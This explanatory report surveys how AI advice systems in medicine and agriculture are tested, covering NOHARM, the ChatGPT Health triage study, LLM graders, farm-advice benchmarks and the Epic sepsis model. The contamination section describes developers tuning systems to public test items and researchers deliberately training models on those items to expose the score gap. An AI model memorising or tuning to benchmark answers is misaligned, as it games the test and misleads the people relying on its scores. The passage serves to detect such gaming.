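| 1 to 3 | No | Commission: severe at 1, moderate at 2, mild at 3 |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise it drops to moderate. For the actions that the physicians considered clearly right or clearly wrong, the three ratings were within two points of one another 95.5% of the time.

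Each case also has ten variants, for a total of 1,000 variants. An LLM proposed changes, such as an extra item of medical history, and specialists chose ones that should not affect the advice. The variants test whether irrelevant details change a system's advice. Because answers to variants of the same case are correlated, the full set of 1,100 provides only about as much information as 115 to 185 independent cases.

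### What NOHARM found

In the latest version, the share of cases with at least one severe error ranges from 2.9% for the best system to 24.6% for the worst, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The comparison with doing nothing applies to patients whose doctor had already seen a need for a specialist, so it is weak evidence about healthy people with minor worries, for whom doing nothing is often right.

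Most of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a test needed to diagnose a disease in time. Doctors may find these errors hard to catch because an incomplete plan can look complete. Omissions made up a larger share of severe errors in weaker systems.

However, the count depends on strict marking. If a plan implies an action without stating it, the grader often records an omission. Many omissions concern counselling and follow-up, which a doctor asking a narrow question may not expect the answer to cover. Wu and colleagues describe the harm that could follow if a clinician treated the answer as complete advice, so the error rates do not predict how many patients would be injured.

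Clinical RAG tools, which look up medical articles or guidelines before they answer, did better than general-purpose models and performed more consistently across the variants. General-purpose models did best when the prompt asked for a complete plan, but several clinical tools did better without that request, probably because their developers had already built in similar instructions.

Whether clinical tools outperform general-purpose models is not settled. Wu and colleagues themselves cite a *Nature Medicine* paper by Vishwanath and colleagues (2026) titled *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*. The results may also depend on which products were tested. The NOHARM team asked several companies for automated access to their clinical tools and could run the full test only on those that provided it. They tested some other products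 by hand, typing in the 100 original cases, and those products scored lower. One company said it had been updating its system during the test and asked for a repeat, so the researchers published both results. The average for clinical tools may not apply to a particular product, so a buyer should look for the score of the exact product on offer.

A second model can catch some errors. When the researchers had one model review another's plan, the result improved only if the final reviewer was strong. Reviewing a different model's work raised the benchmark's combined score by about 2.6 points more than self-review did. Models from different companies seem to make partly different mistakes.

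The NOHARM cases are written questions, mostly about non-urgent outpatient care, and the experts who rated the actions worked largely in academic hospitals. The system answers once and cannot look through the patient's records. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a system would do well in emergency care or in conversations with patients.

### How to tell whether a system has seen the answers

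Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers get into a model's training data, which can let the model score well from memory. Developers may cause this by accident, because they train models on text from the internet, or they may tune a product to a public test to rank higher on it.

Wu and colleagues published 30% of their cases in June 2026 and kept 70% private. A contaminated system, meaning one that has already seen the public cases, should do much better on those than on the private ones. To measure this gap, the researchers deliberately contaminated two systems. They gave one, based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, the public cases and expert recommendations along with every question. They trained the other, a small medical model called MedGemma, on the public cases until it had memorised them.

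Both cheats were nearly perfect on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the ranked systems showed this pattern, which is good evidence that they had not heavily memorised the published cases. With so few cases, though, the test could miss a small advantage.

Private cases may not stay private, because testing a commercial product requires sending the questions to the company's computers, and the company could store them. The NOHARM team asked the makers of clinical tools for connections that retain no data.

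### The triage test of ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York published their triage test of ChatGPT Health on 23 February 2026. They ran the test after the January launch but before OpenAI began the wider release to US users in July. A developer could run the same kind of test before any release.

The safety test of ChatGPT Health used 60 vignettes from 21 areas of medicine. Physicians set the right level of urgency for each one using guidelines from 56 medical societies, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). The four levels were to stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department immediately. Half the vignettes gave only symptoms and history, and the other half also included measurements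 such as laboratory results.

The researchers made the 16 variants of each vignette by changing the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced a barrier to getting care, and whether the message played down the symptoms. In all 960 messages, they told ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions.

Thirty-three of 64 answers (52%) under-triaged an emergency, 28 of them about the man with asthma and five about the diabetic emergency. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* reports that playing down the symptoms also made less urgent recommendations more likely, with an odds ratio of 11.7. An odds ratio that large would raise a 10% chance of a less urgent recommendation to about 57%. This may matter in practice because people often tell a chatbot that their family thinks their symptoms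 are nothing.

OpenAI's June 2026 article on its health work does not mention the study, but it describes improvements in the same area, including that GPT-5.5 Instant misses fewer warning signs than older models. OpenAI also monitors health conversations for possible factual errors. It reports that the share of replies with at least one flagged error fell by 71% in two months, but it did not publish the underlying rate. None of these results comes from repeating the Mount Sinai test on the updated product.

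Fraile Navarro and colleagues came closest to a retest. They ran the original 60 vignettes on six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but could not test ChatGPT Health because OpenAI did not offer it in Australia. They varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer separately. An LLM rewrote the vignettes to sound like a patient, and a physician checked that the facts and the urgency were unchanged.

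| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Overall accuracy changed by less than six points, but the rate of missed emergencies tripled between the first row and the last. But in an earlier experiment with a differently written asthma case, having to choose a letter made two models look less safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. GPT-5.2 recommended it in four of 25 answers with letters and in all 25 when writing freely. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

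This is partly because free-text advice often depends on something the patient has yet to check. About 60% of the free-text answers made the urgency conditional, for example by telling a patient to go to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was above a certain level. A marker who has to reduce that advice to one of four urgency levels may record a missed emergency. Whether the patient would get to hospital in time might depend on having a glucose meter.

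The reference answers are also open to dispute. The physician who audited the answers did not agree that the asthma case without measurements clearly needed the emergency department. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also found that ChatGPT Health made only one error in four when given the basic version of each emergency vignette, without the 16 variations.

The effect of the answer format and the dispute over the asthma case are further reasons to doubt the 52% figure. But they do not establish that ChatGPT Health is safe, because nobody has shown that it would have corrected its advice in a longer conversation.

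Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing the patient's answers in advance, so that a chatbot can ask questions before the tester marks its advice. They consider this the most important missing experiment. In the asthma case, the script might include how well the man can speak and whether the inhaler has helped, with each fact given only if the chatbot asks for it. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that the decisive test is real-world triage, where human clinicians still do better.

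Developers should test the answer format that users will see, at least one other format, and the instructions given to the model. In a single run, Fraile Navarro and colleagues told GPT-5.3 Instant to reason like a frontline clinician and consider separately how serious a condition was and how soon it needed attention. The model was 90% accurate, compared with 74% when it answered patient-style messages in free text without that instruction.

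### Testing the same model in several set-ups

Developers can also measure how much a product's design affects its safety. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models in six set-ups on RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. The models ranged from very small ones to some of the largest with public weights.

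A radiologist labelled every answer option by how dangerous choosing it would be, and a second radiologist independently did the same. A high-risk error is a wrong choice that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement. The researchers also asked each model the same question repeatedly and measured its confidence by how stable its answers were. In the table, a confident dangerous error is a dangerous wrong choice with confidence of at least 0.80.

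| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Confident dangerous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| Standard RAG | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Agentic RAG, which searches and reasons in several steps | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| An expert's explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
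| An expert's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

Agentic RAG was more accurate than standard RAG but made more confident dangerous errors. A developer who compared only accuracy would choose agentic RAG and miss the increase in these errors. The distracting sentence lowered accuracy by less than two points but raised high-risk errors by about a third.

The set-up explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, and the model family, such as Llama or Qwen, explained 8%. For confident dangerous errors, the figures were 38% and 17%. Wind and colleagues conclude that safety depends on how developers deploy a model and cannot be inferred from its accuracy or size.

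That conclusion relies heavily on the last two rows of the table. The experts wrote those explanations knowing the right answer, so no hospital could supply them for a new patient, and the researchers treat them as an upper limit. Across the other four set-ups, the average rate of high-risk errors varied only from 9.6% to 12.0%, while the accuracy of different model families on the question alone varied by about 18 points. The study strongly supports giving models good evidence, but it does not show that choosing between today's search methods matters more than choosing a good model.

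Confidence was a poor warning sign of high-risk errors. When only the question was given, average confidence was 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors. Adding the expert's explanation widened the gap, but confidence in high-risk errors was still above 80%. A product that shows an answer only when the model is confident would therefore still show many high-risk errors.

Asking a model the same question several times or combining models did not help much either. Taking the most common of up to 20 answers changed the average results by less than one point. When groups of three models voted after seeing only the question, all three chose the same wrong answer to 5.9% of questions. Errors were also concentrated in certain questions, and on the 15 worst, between 53% and 97% of the models made a high-risk error. Developers should read such questions one by one, because they may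 reveal a gap in the reference documents or a mistake in the test.

### When an LLM marks the answers

Physicians are too slow and expensive to mark hundreds of thousands of answers, so many benchmarks use an LLM grader, a large language model that marks another system's output. In HealthBench, the grader checks each reply against the physicians' criteria. In NOHARM, one model picks out the actions in an answer and matches them to the experts' list, and a second model reviews the matches for mistakes.

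To measure whether two markers agree, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

**κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)**

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the markers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two markers each call 90% of answers safe, they would agree on 82% of answers by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

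Wu and colleagues compared their grader with three physicians on 1,410 judgments about whether an answer had covered an action. They measured agreement using a form of kappa that gives part credit for near misses. The grader agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, with average kappas of 0.80 and 0.78 respectively.

LLM graders do much worse when the question is vague. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa had five models score 2,849 medical answers from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, such as misinformation and loss of privacy. One model's social harm scores were about twice the group's average, and another's misinformation scores were less than half the average. They also cite a study by Nasser in which LLM graders barely agreed with each other on absolute scores, although each was consistent with itself.

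The difference probably comes from the task. The NOHARM grader only has to check whether an answer includes an action that experts have already rated, while a model that scores "social harm" from 0 to 1 has to rely on its own medical knowledge and decide what a score of 0.4 means. Developers who want reliable automatic marking should have experts make the difficult judgments in advance, so that the grader only has to answer a narrow question.

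Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa deal with the disagreement by taking the median of the five scores, so that one extreme score cannot decide the result. They flagged 13.4% of answers to MedQA questions as critical this way. But a median doesn't help if most of the graders miss the same errors. One of the five graders had also written the answers, and earlier research has found that LLM graders tend to favour their own output and longer answers.

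The NOHARM team tested whether graders favoured their own company's models or longer answers. Graders from Anthropic and Google also ranked OpenAI's models highest among general-purpose models, so favouritism by one company's grader could not explain that result. Penalising long answers left the ranking almost unchanged.

Disagreement with a grader may also have little to do with how well it reads. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two LLM graders to convert free-text triage advice into one of the four levels, and the two assigned different levels to 11.5% of answers. A physician then re-examined 15 contested answers and agreed with at least one grader every time about what the chatbot had recommended. But the physician agreed with the benchmark's reference answer about what the patient should have done in only six of the 15, so the main dispute was about medicine and a better grader would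 not have resolved it.

A developer can check a grader by having at least two physicians mark a sample of answers without seeing the grader's marks. The physicians' agreement with each other shows how much agreement to expect between them and the grader. The sample should include extra answers with severe errors, because these dangerous answers are rare and a grader can miss them while still having a good overall kappa.

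Small marking errors matter most when the system is good. Suppose a system makes severe errors in 30 of 1,000 answers. A grader that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other answers will find 27 real errors and about 19 false ones. The measured error rate is then 4.6% instead of 3%, and about four in ten of the flagged answers are fine. If the developer knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, a standard formula from epidemiology corrects the rate:

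**true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

With the unrounded measured rate of 4.64%, this gives 0.0264/0.88, which is 3%. This method corrects the overall rate but doesn't show which flags are wrong, so physicians still need to read every answer the grader marks as severe. They should also read a random sample of the answers it passes to find errors it missed.

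## Tests on farming questions

Developers can test farm advice with written questions, much as they test medical advice. In an early example, *Large language models and agricultural extension services* (*Nature Food*, 2023), Tzachor, Devare and colleagues asked the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of ChatGPT about growing cassava in Nigeria. Silverberg reports in *For Farmers, Are AI Chatbots Worth the Risk?* (2024) that ChatGPT gave wrong information on planting time, seed rate (how much to plant in a given area), and how much fertiliser to apply and when. It also got the timing of a herbicide wrong, which could have badly damaged the crop.

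In *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?* Koo, Devare and King, who worked on the research, describe a different fault. They found ChatGPT's advice on weeds "not technically inaccurate" but not very helpful. Some of it ignored the crop's growth stage, and some called for materials that a poor farmer might not be able to afford. The two accounts may concern different answers. Both versions of ChatGPT are long out of date, but testers still need to check for both faults, because a wrong dose can ruin a crop and correct advice doesn't help a farmer who can't carry it out.

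### Why reference answers are hard to write

The right amount of fertiliser can differ between neighbouring fields, whereas a severe asthma attack needs much the same treatment in Nairobi as in London. Agronomists in Kenya and India wrote test questions for the AIEP initiative, the project behind the five advice services in Kenya and Bihar. Collis and colleagues report that it was difficult to write non-trivial questions that had one correct answer in every context. The answer often depended on what the farmer had grown on the plot before, how much fertiliser was already in the ground, and which inputs the farmer could find and afford.

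One example is a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, who asks when to plant because the rains are late. A good answer depends on the current weather forecast, so a reference answer from one week may be wrong the next.

Location also determines which products are legal. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, by researchers at Digital Green, notes that advice on rice pests differs substantially between Bihar and western Kenya because the pests and the regulations differ. It warns that pesticide approvals and pests' resistance can change within one to three years. Developers should therefore record a location and a review date with every reference answer.

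Digital Green's expert reviewers agreed more than 90% of the time on doses and application rates, but less often on timing or on the choice between organic and chemical methods. Where both methods are legitimate, they record both.

Results are hard to interpret when a test leaves out the context. Durgude's *Can AI Teach Farmers?* compares crop plans from four chatbots with standard practice for the Borlaug Institute for South Asia (BISA), but does not name the crop or the place. The standard sowing date was 30 March. Gemini suggested 1 April, DeepSeek 15 March, ChatGPT 1 March and a chatbot called Julious 15 April. Durgude calls DeepSeek's date the closest, although it was 15 days off and Gemini's was only two days off.

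DeepSeek's fertiliser doses came closest to the standard ones. ChatGPT recommended too little phosphorus and potassium, and Julious gave the least adequate doses. The chatbots often didn't advise splitting the fertiliser into several applications. But Durgude gave standard practice a perfect score by definition, so a chatbot lost marks for any departure from it, even one that might have suited a particular field.

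Testers can reduce the problem by writing the place, season, variety, soil results and budget into the question. They can also leave out an important fact and give marks to systems that ask for it.

### AI AgriBench and general agronomy

AI AgriBench, which a consortium led by the University of Illinois released in January 2026, avoids the problem by leaving out local context. According to *AI-AgriBench* (Adve, Becker and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini wrote the questions and reference answers from passages in a collection of mostly US extension publications. The team told the model to write questions that a farmer might ask, to answer them only from the passage, and to avoid references to any region.

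This produced 84,385 pairs of questions and answers. Software removed duplicates, overly technical questions, and answers that the passage did not support, leaving about 43,000 pairs. Experts in production farming then reviewed 951 of the pairs, and the team kept the 416 that received only good ratings.

Of the 663 pairs with at least two reviewers, 85 received both a good and a bad rating. As with NOHARM's cases, leaving out the disputed pairs probably removes useful questions, in this instance those whose answers depend on the farm.

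Three LLM graders compare each answer with the reference answer and mark it from 0 to 100 for accuracy, relevance, completeness and conciseness. No model grades its own answers. Several systems scored above 95% for accuracy and more than half scored above 90%, so the team considers the test saturated. The best models lost marks mainly for long answers.

Adding RAG did not significantly improve accuracy. The models did about as well on 146 questions from documents published after September 2024, when many of the models had finished training. This suggests that they did not simply memorise the source documents, although new extension leaflets may repeat old advice.

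The accuracy score is an average mark, so a system with 400 perfect answers and 16 disastrous ones would get 96%. The team plans to add a separate measure for harmful recommendations.

The benchmark also leaves most farm decisions untested. One question is how to work out the right amount of nitrogen fertiliser from the soil's biological activity, and the reference answer starts with a soil test. That advice is sound almost anywhere, and a model can give it without knowing anything about the field. The farmer still has to turn the results into kilograms of fertiliser, which this version of the benchmark does not test. It also does not test choosing a seed variety or a product, using weather forecasts and prices, or diagnosing a disease from a photograph. Because its sources are mostly American, a high score is weak evidence that a model would advise a smallholder in Bihar or Ghana well.

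The Center for Digital Agriculture's *Building Trust in AI Agronomy Through Transparent Benchmarking* explains that the consortium keeps the question-and-answer pairs confidential so that developers can't tune their products to them. However, developers who enter the ranking receive the questions and send back their systems' answers, so the scores depend partly on the developers' honesty.

Harder exam questions can again separate stronger models from weaker ones. *AgriEval* (2025) has 14,697 multiple-choice questions, largely from Chinese university exams, and its builders extended single-answer questions to seven options. The best of 51 models scored 63%. Those models are now old, so today's may do much better. But answering a difficult exam question about plant genetics correctly is little evidence that a model can choose a safe herbicide for a particular field.

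### Scoring an answer fact by fact

Digital Green built a test called DG-EVAL to measure whether advice contains the local details that farmers need. Four reviewers with 5 to 10 years' experience corrected chatbot answers to farmers' questions. An LLM then split the corrected answers into single facts, each with one instruction and details such as the dose or date. The 11,966 answers from Bihar yielded 110,723 facts, or about nine per answer.

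To score a new answer, an LLM first splits it into facts in the same way, dropping greetings and general disclaimers. It then matches these facts to the experts' list by meaning, so "three weeks" matches "21 days". "Apply urea after transplanting" does not match an instruction that gives a dose and a date. The scores are:

**Recall = matched facts / facts on the experts' list**

**Precision = matched facts / facts in the system's answer**

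**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

Recall falls when the system leaves out something the experts included, and precision falls when it adds something they did not. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

Suppose a farmer asks a chatbot how to use urea on transplanted rice. The experts' list has five facts: apply 120 kg per hectare, split it into two doses, give the first at 21 days, give the second at 45 days, and make sure the soil is moist. The chatbot replies, "Apply 120 kg of urea per hectare in two doses. Give the first three weeks after transplanting and the second at 65 days. Weed the field first. Rusty spots on the leaves may mean the crop needs zinc."

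| Fact in the chatbot's answer | Result |
|---|---|
| Apply 120 kg per hectare | Match |
| Split it into two doses | Match |
| Give the first dose at three weeks | Match |
| Give the second dose at 65 days | Contradicts the experts' 45 days |
| Weed the field first | Not on the list |
| Rusty spots may mean a lack of zinc | Not on the list |

The answer matches three of the experts' five facts, so its recall is 60%. Three of its own six facts match, so its precision is 50%, and its F1 is about 55%. The advice on weeds and zinc may be sensible, but it lowers precision as much as false advice would.

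The last step is to look for contradictions. If the chatbot had recommended 1,200 kg of urea, its recall would have dropped to 40%, just as if it had left out the dose. Yet a tenfold overdose could ruin the crop, while a farmer who gets no dose can still ask for one. DG-EVAL therefore flags opposite instructions and conflicting numbers separately and grades how serious they are. One of its examples is an answer that recommends 5 ml of the insecticide imidacloprid per litre of water instead of 0.5 ml.

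DG-EVAL also checks whether an answer is relevant and specific. To count as specific, a fact has to support a decision and usually include at least two details, such as a place, time or quantity. But a specific answer can still be wrong, as the spraying plan for Wu's sesame was.

The researchers tested models on 1,197 questions kept out of training. GPT-4o included only 28.5% of the experts' facts (its recall), with a precision of 65%. After it was trained on the human-reviewed facts, its recall rose to 51% and its precision fell to 52%. A small model, Llama 3 8B, had a precision of 94% but a recall of only 13%, because its answers contained very few facts.

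These recall figures are lower than AI AgriBench's marks above 90%, but the two tests used different questions, mostly different models and different marking. A farmer with a narrow question may not need all nine facts that an expert would include. The trained models may also have learned which facts these reviewers tend to mention. In a separate comparison, agronomists who did not know which model wrote each answer preferred the trained version of GPT-4o mini on 203 of 308 questions, so the training probably brought some real improvement.

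The effect of training on safety is less certain. On 200 questions about pesticides, the untrained models produced about six contradictions and the trained ones three, after a second model had rewritten the trained models' facts as friendly advice. The researchers call this result preliminary. Average scores also hid weak results on some topics. The trained GPT-4o mini had an F1 of 61% on irrigation but only 23% on when to harvest vegetables.

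The choice of reference also affects the scores. A general method that checks facts against Wikipedia rated the trained GPT-4o mini slightly lower than the untrained one. Wikipedia has little on fertiliser schedules in Bihar, so the method may have failed to confirm correct local advice.

### When agronomists mark the answers

The AIEP set has 114 questions in English with answers written by agronomists in Kenya and India. The agronomists chose some of the questions themselves, and others were common among 28,896 questions that users had sent to the services. Collis and colleagues have not published the set, to keep it out of models' training data.

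Agronomists then marked several models' answers for factual correctness, comprehensiveness, relevance, actionability and ease of understanding. All the models scored very highly, with no statistically significant differences between them. An LLM grader gave similar marks, sometimes slightly lower. Measures that count the words shared with the reference answer agreed less well with the agronomists, since two good answers can use different words.

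The high ratings are encouraging, but an agronomist reading an answer can't see the farmer's field and doesn't know their budget. In AIEP's own survey of about 800 farmers, the main reason farmers gave for not recommending a service was incomplete or irrelevant information.

American specialists have been harsher. GROW's *Battle of the Bots* describes a test by four weed scientists, who put 24 questions to ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and ExtensionBot, a non-profit chatbot that draws on US extension material. They marked each answer as excellent (3 points), good (2), fair (1) or poor (0). ChatGPT came first with 60% of the available points, and the others scored between 51% and 56%. GROW compares 60% to a school grade of D-minus, but on this scale it is an average of 1.8 points per answer, close to "good". The bots often changed their answers when the scientists repeated a question, so small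 differences between their scores mean little.

Penn State's extension service asked eight AI systems ten practical questions about growing cucumbers and compared the answers with its own publications and production manuals. According to *AI Tools Show Lacking When it comes to Agricultural Decision-Making* (2026), the free version of Gemini and Grok 3 did relatively well. Other systems gave incomplete or very general answers, and some answers could have misled farmers in particular regions. The questions covered pests, pesticides and nutrients, but for only one crop. With so few questions, even a system that answered all ten correctly could fail on about a quarter of similar ones. Penn State launched its own AI adviser, Tilva, in early 2026, so it has an interest in showing that general chatbots fall short.

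Advice can also suit one farmer and not another in the same village. Magalhaes, Singaraju and Koo, in *How accurately do the large language models (LLMs) powering chatbots respond*, tested five models on questions from women farmers in India. An earlier version, *Assessment of how well Large Language Models (LLMs) answer questions* (2025), lists all 15 questions. One is whether women can have the same access as men to inputs such as seed and fertiliser. All five models answered yes, but only three mentioned the obstacles.

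That answer may be legally correct but still misleading. Magalhaes and colleagues note that women own only about 11% of the agricultural land held by rural landowning households in India, which makes it harder for them to get credit. When a woman asked for technology to reduce her workload, GPT-4o, Claude and Llama mainly suggested manual tools such as hand weeders, though motorised tools would save more labour. Claude denied that informal rules restrict women's access to resources, on the grounds that such rules are not legal.

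The researchers compared the answers qualitatively and asked no follow-up questions. They also told the models to keep replies brief enough for WhatsApp, which may explain some of the missing detail. Their results apply to models from 2024, but the method is easy to reuse. A developer can ask a system the same question while posing as a woman without land, a tenant and a large landowner, then check whether each could act on the reply.

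### Checking pesticide advice against the rules

The chatbots in GROW's test did worst on questions about herbicide labels, which set out how a farmer may use a product. The three general chatbots scored between 19% and 33% on these questions, and ExtensionBot scored 43%. When a tester asked whether the herbicide clethodim can control grasses in alfalfa, all four correctly said yes. But they left out important details, such as which grasses clethodim does not kill or that mixing it with another product could make it less effective, and none told the user to read the label.

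Old versions of labels also remain online, and a chatbot may rely on one that no longer applies. ExtensionBot's higher score suggests that using a restricted set of sources can help with such questions, even though RAG helped little on AI AgriBench's general questions.

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Pezego-HITL*, tested whether advice obeys the rules as well as whether it is useful. Their product drafts advice on pests and diseases for farmers in Ghana, and extension officers check the drafts. The researchers ran it on 1,240 simulated pest reports from two regions. An LLM grader then calculated two scores:

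- The policy alignment rate is the share of answers that break none of the rules, such as recommending only registered pesticides and keeping to the required interval before harvest.
- The agronomic utility rate is the average share of required details, such as dose, dilution and safety instructions, that the answers include.

An answer that obeys nine rules out of ten scores zero for policy alignment, because one illegal pesticide makes the advice unacceptable. Utility allows partial credit, so an answer with nine of ten useful details scores 0.9. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4 nano, a small model.

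| Set-up | Policy alignment | Agronomic utility |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 62% | 78% |
| Standard RAG | 71% | 84% |
| Lookup in a structured database | 83% | 88% |
| Several models that check and rewrite drafts | 89% | 90% |
| Full product | 94% | 95% |

The largest improvement came from replacing a general document search with a structured database. A search for similar passages may find the right pesticide but not the rule that forbids it at the crop's current growth stage, while a database can check the crop, stage and product together.

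Even with the full product, about 74 of the 1,240 answers broke at least one rule. The product answered 739 of the reports by reusing advice that officers had approved for the same crop, pest and growth stage. Real reports may repeat one another less often than simulated ones. Developers need to withdraw stored advice when a pesticide loses its approval.

Officers reviewed 135 reports during training workshops, accepting 116 and making substantive changes to 19. These reports were separate from the 1,240 simulated answers, which officers did not review. The researchers used the officers' decisions to check the LLM grader, which flagged 16 of the 19 changed reports and two of the accepted ones. Those counts give an accuracy of 96% and a kappa of 0.84, but Li and colleagues report 92% and 0.77, so at least one of the figures is wrong.

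A bigger weakness is that an officer's change does not always mean the draft broke a rule. Officers often added a local brand name, an exact dilution or advice on inspecting the field. The comparison is therefore only indirect evidence that the grader can recognise illegal advice. A better check would include drafts with deliberate violations, such as a banned ingredient or a harvest date too soon after spraying, and count how many the grader catches.

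### Errors from speech and translation

Most of these tests used written English, so they missed the errors that speech and translation software can add. If each of four steps preserves the meaning 95% of the time and their errors are independent, about 81% of questions keep their meaning through all four.

A component that works well alone can work poorly in combination with others. To improve speech recognition in Gikuyu, a Kenyan language, Digital Green and two partners collected 275 hours of recordings from more than 500 farmers and validated 76 hours of them. Collis and colleagues describe the resulting program as the best available for Gikuyu at the time. But results were much worse when the partners combined speech recognition with translation.

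The accent marks on some Gikuyu vowels may be part of the reason. Speech programs differ in which marks they write. Native speakers can still tell what a word means, but a translation program may produce a substantially different sentence. Gikuyu also has no standard spelling, so a test that accepts only one spelling of each word counts some good transcripts as wrong. A developer who tested only the transcripts could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well the product works.

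Testers learn more by putting the same questions through the whole product in several forms, as typed English, as typed text in the farmer's language, and as recordings of farmers outdoors. They then mark all the final answers against the same reference answers. If 90 of 100 answers are right for typed English, 84 for typed Hindi and 65 for spoken Hindi, most of the drop comes from handling speech. The recordings should include many names of crops, pests and chemicals, because a program can transcribe 19 of 20 words correctly and still miss the one that names the crop.

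## Tests on past records and silent trials on live cases

A written test contains only the facts its writers chose to include, whereas real patients' records have gaps and mistakes, and one year's weather may be unlike any before it. Developers can test a system on such data without changing anyone's treatment or planting. They can run it on past cases with known outcomes, or on live cases while hiding its output from the people who make the decisions.

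### Choosing data for external validation

External validation means testing a system on data from places or times that were not used to build it. A developer with five years of records from three hospitals could build the system on the first four years from two of them. Testing it on the fifth year from those two hospitals would show whether it still works as patients and treatments change. Testing it on the third hospital's records would show whether it works with different staff, equipment and record-keeping.

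Dividing one set of records at random is easier than obtaining outside data, but both parts then share the same equipment and habits. López Medina (2026), in *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies*, reviewed 46 frameworks for evaluating medical AI and classed any that accept such a split as inadequate. The top rating, which 11.4% earned, required independent outside data and attention to how researchers had collected it. Most of the rest used only partial strategies, so a developer could follow a published framework faithfully and still test on poor data.

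The same patient should not appear in both the data used to build the system and the data used to test it, and photographs of the same leaf should not be split between the two. The system should also receive only the information it would have had when making its prediction. Hospitals add some diagnosis codes after a patient has gone home, so a model that uses those codes will perform better on old records than on a ward, where the codes are not yet available.

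Many validation studies report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect system 1. The AUC doesn't depend on any alarm threshold, so a hospital can't use it to predict how many alarms to expect. *Transforming sepsis management* therefore recommends also measuring sensitivity and positive predictive value at the thresholds that clinicians would use.

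The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends more on the number of patients with the disease than on the total number of records. If a system catches 80% of cases, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 100 cases and 4 points with 400, however many healthy patients the records include.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company's fact sheet gave a performance range equivalent to an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

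In *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and other researchers at Michigan Medicine tested the Epic Sepsis Model on records of 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021). The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert score of 6, it detected 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026).

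Timing may explain part of the gap. The Michigan team left out scores that came after a clinician had already stepped in. The first version of the model also used antibiotic orders as an input. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the possible causes of its poor results. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alarm that follows the order adds little. In a study by Kamran and others that Dutta and colleagues cite, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than chance, when only predictions made before treatment counted.

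Michigan's result did not apply everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the Epic sepsis model with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools as a group had lower and more variable AUCs in outside studies than in the company's own reports.

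In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital system trains further on its own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare the four fairly, they set each system's alarm threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
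| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

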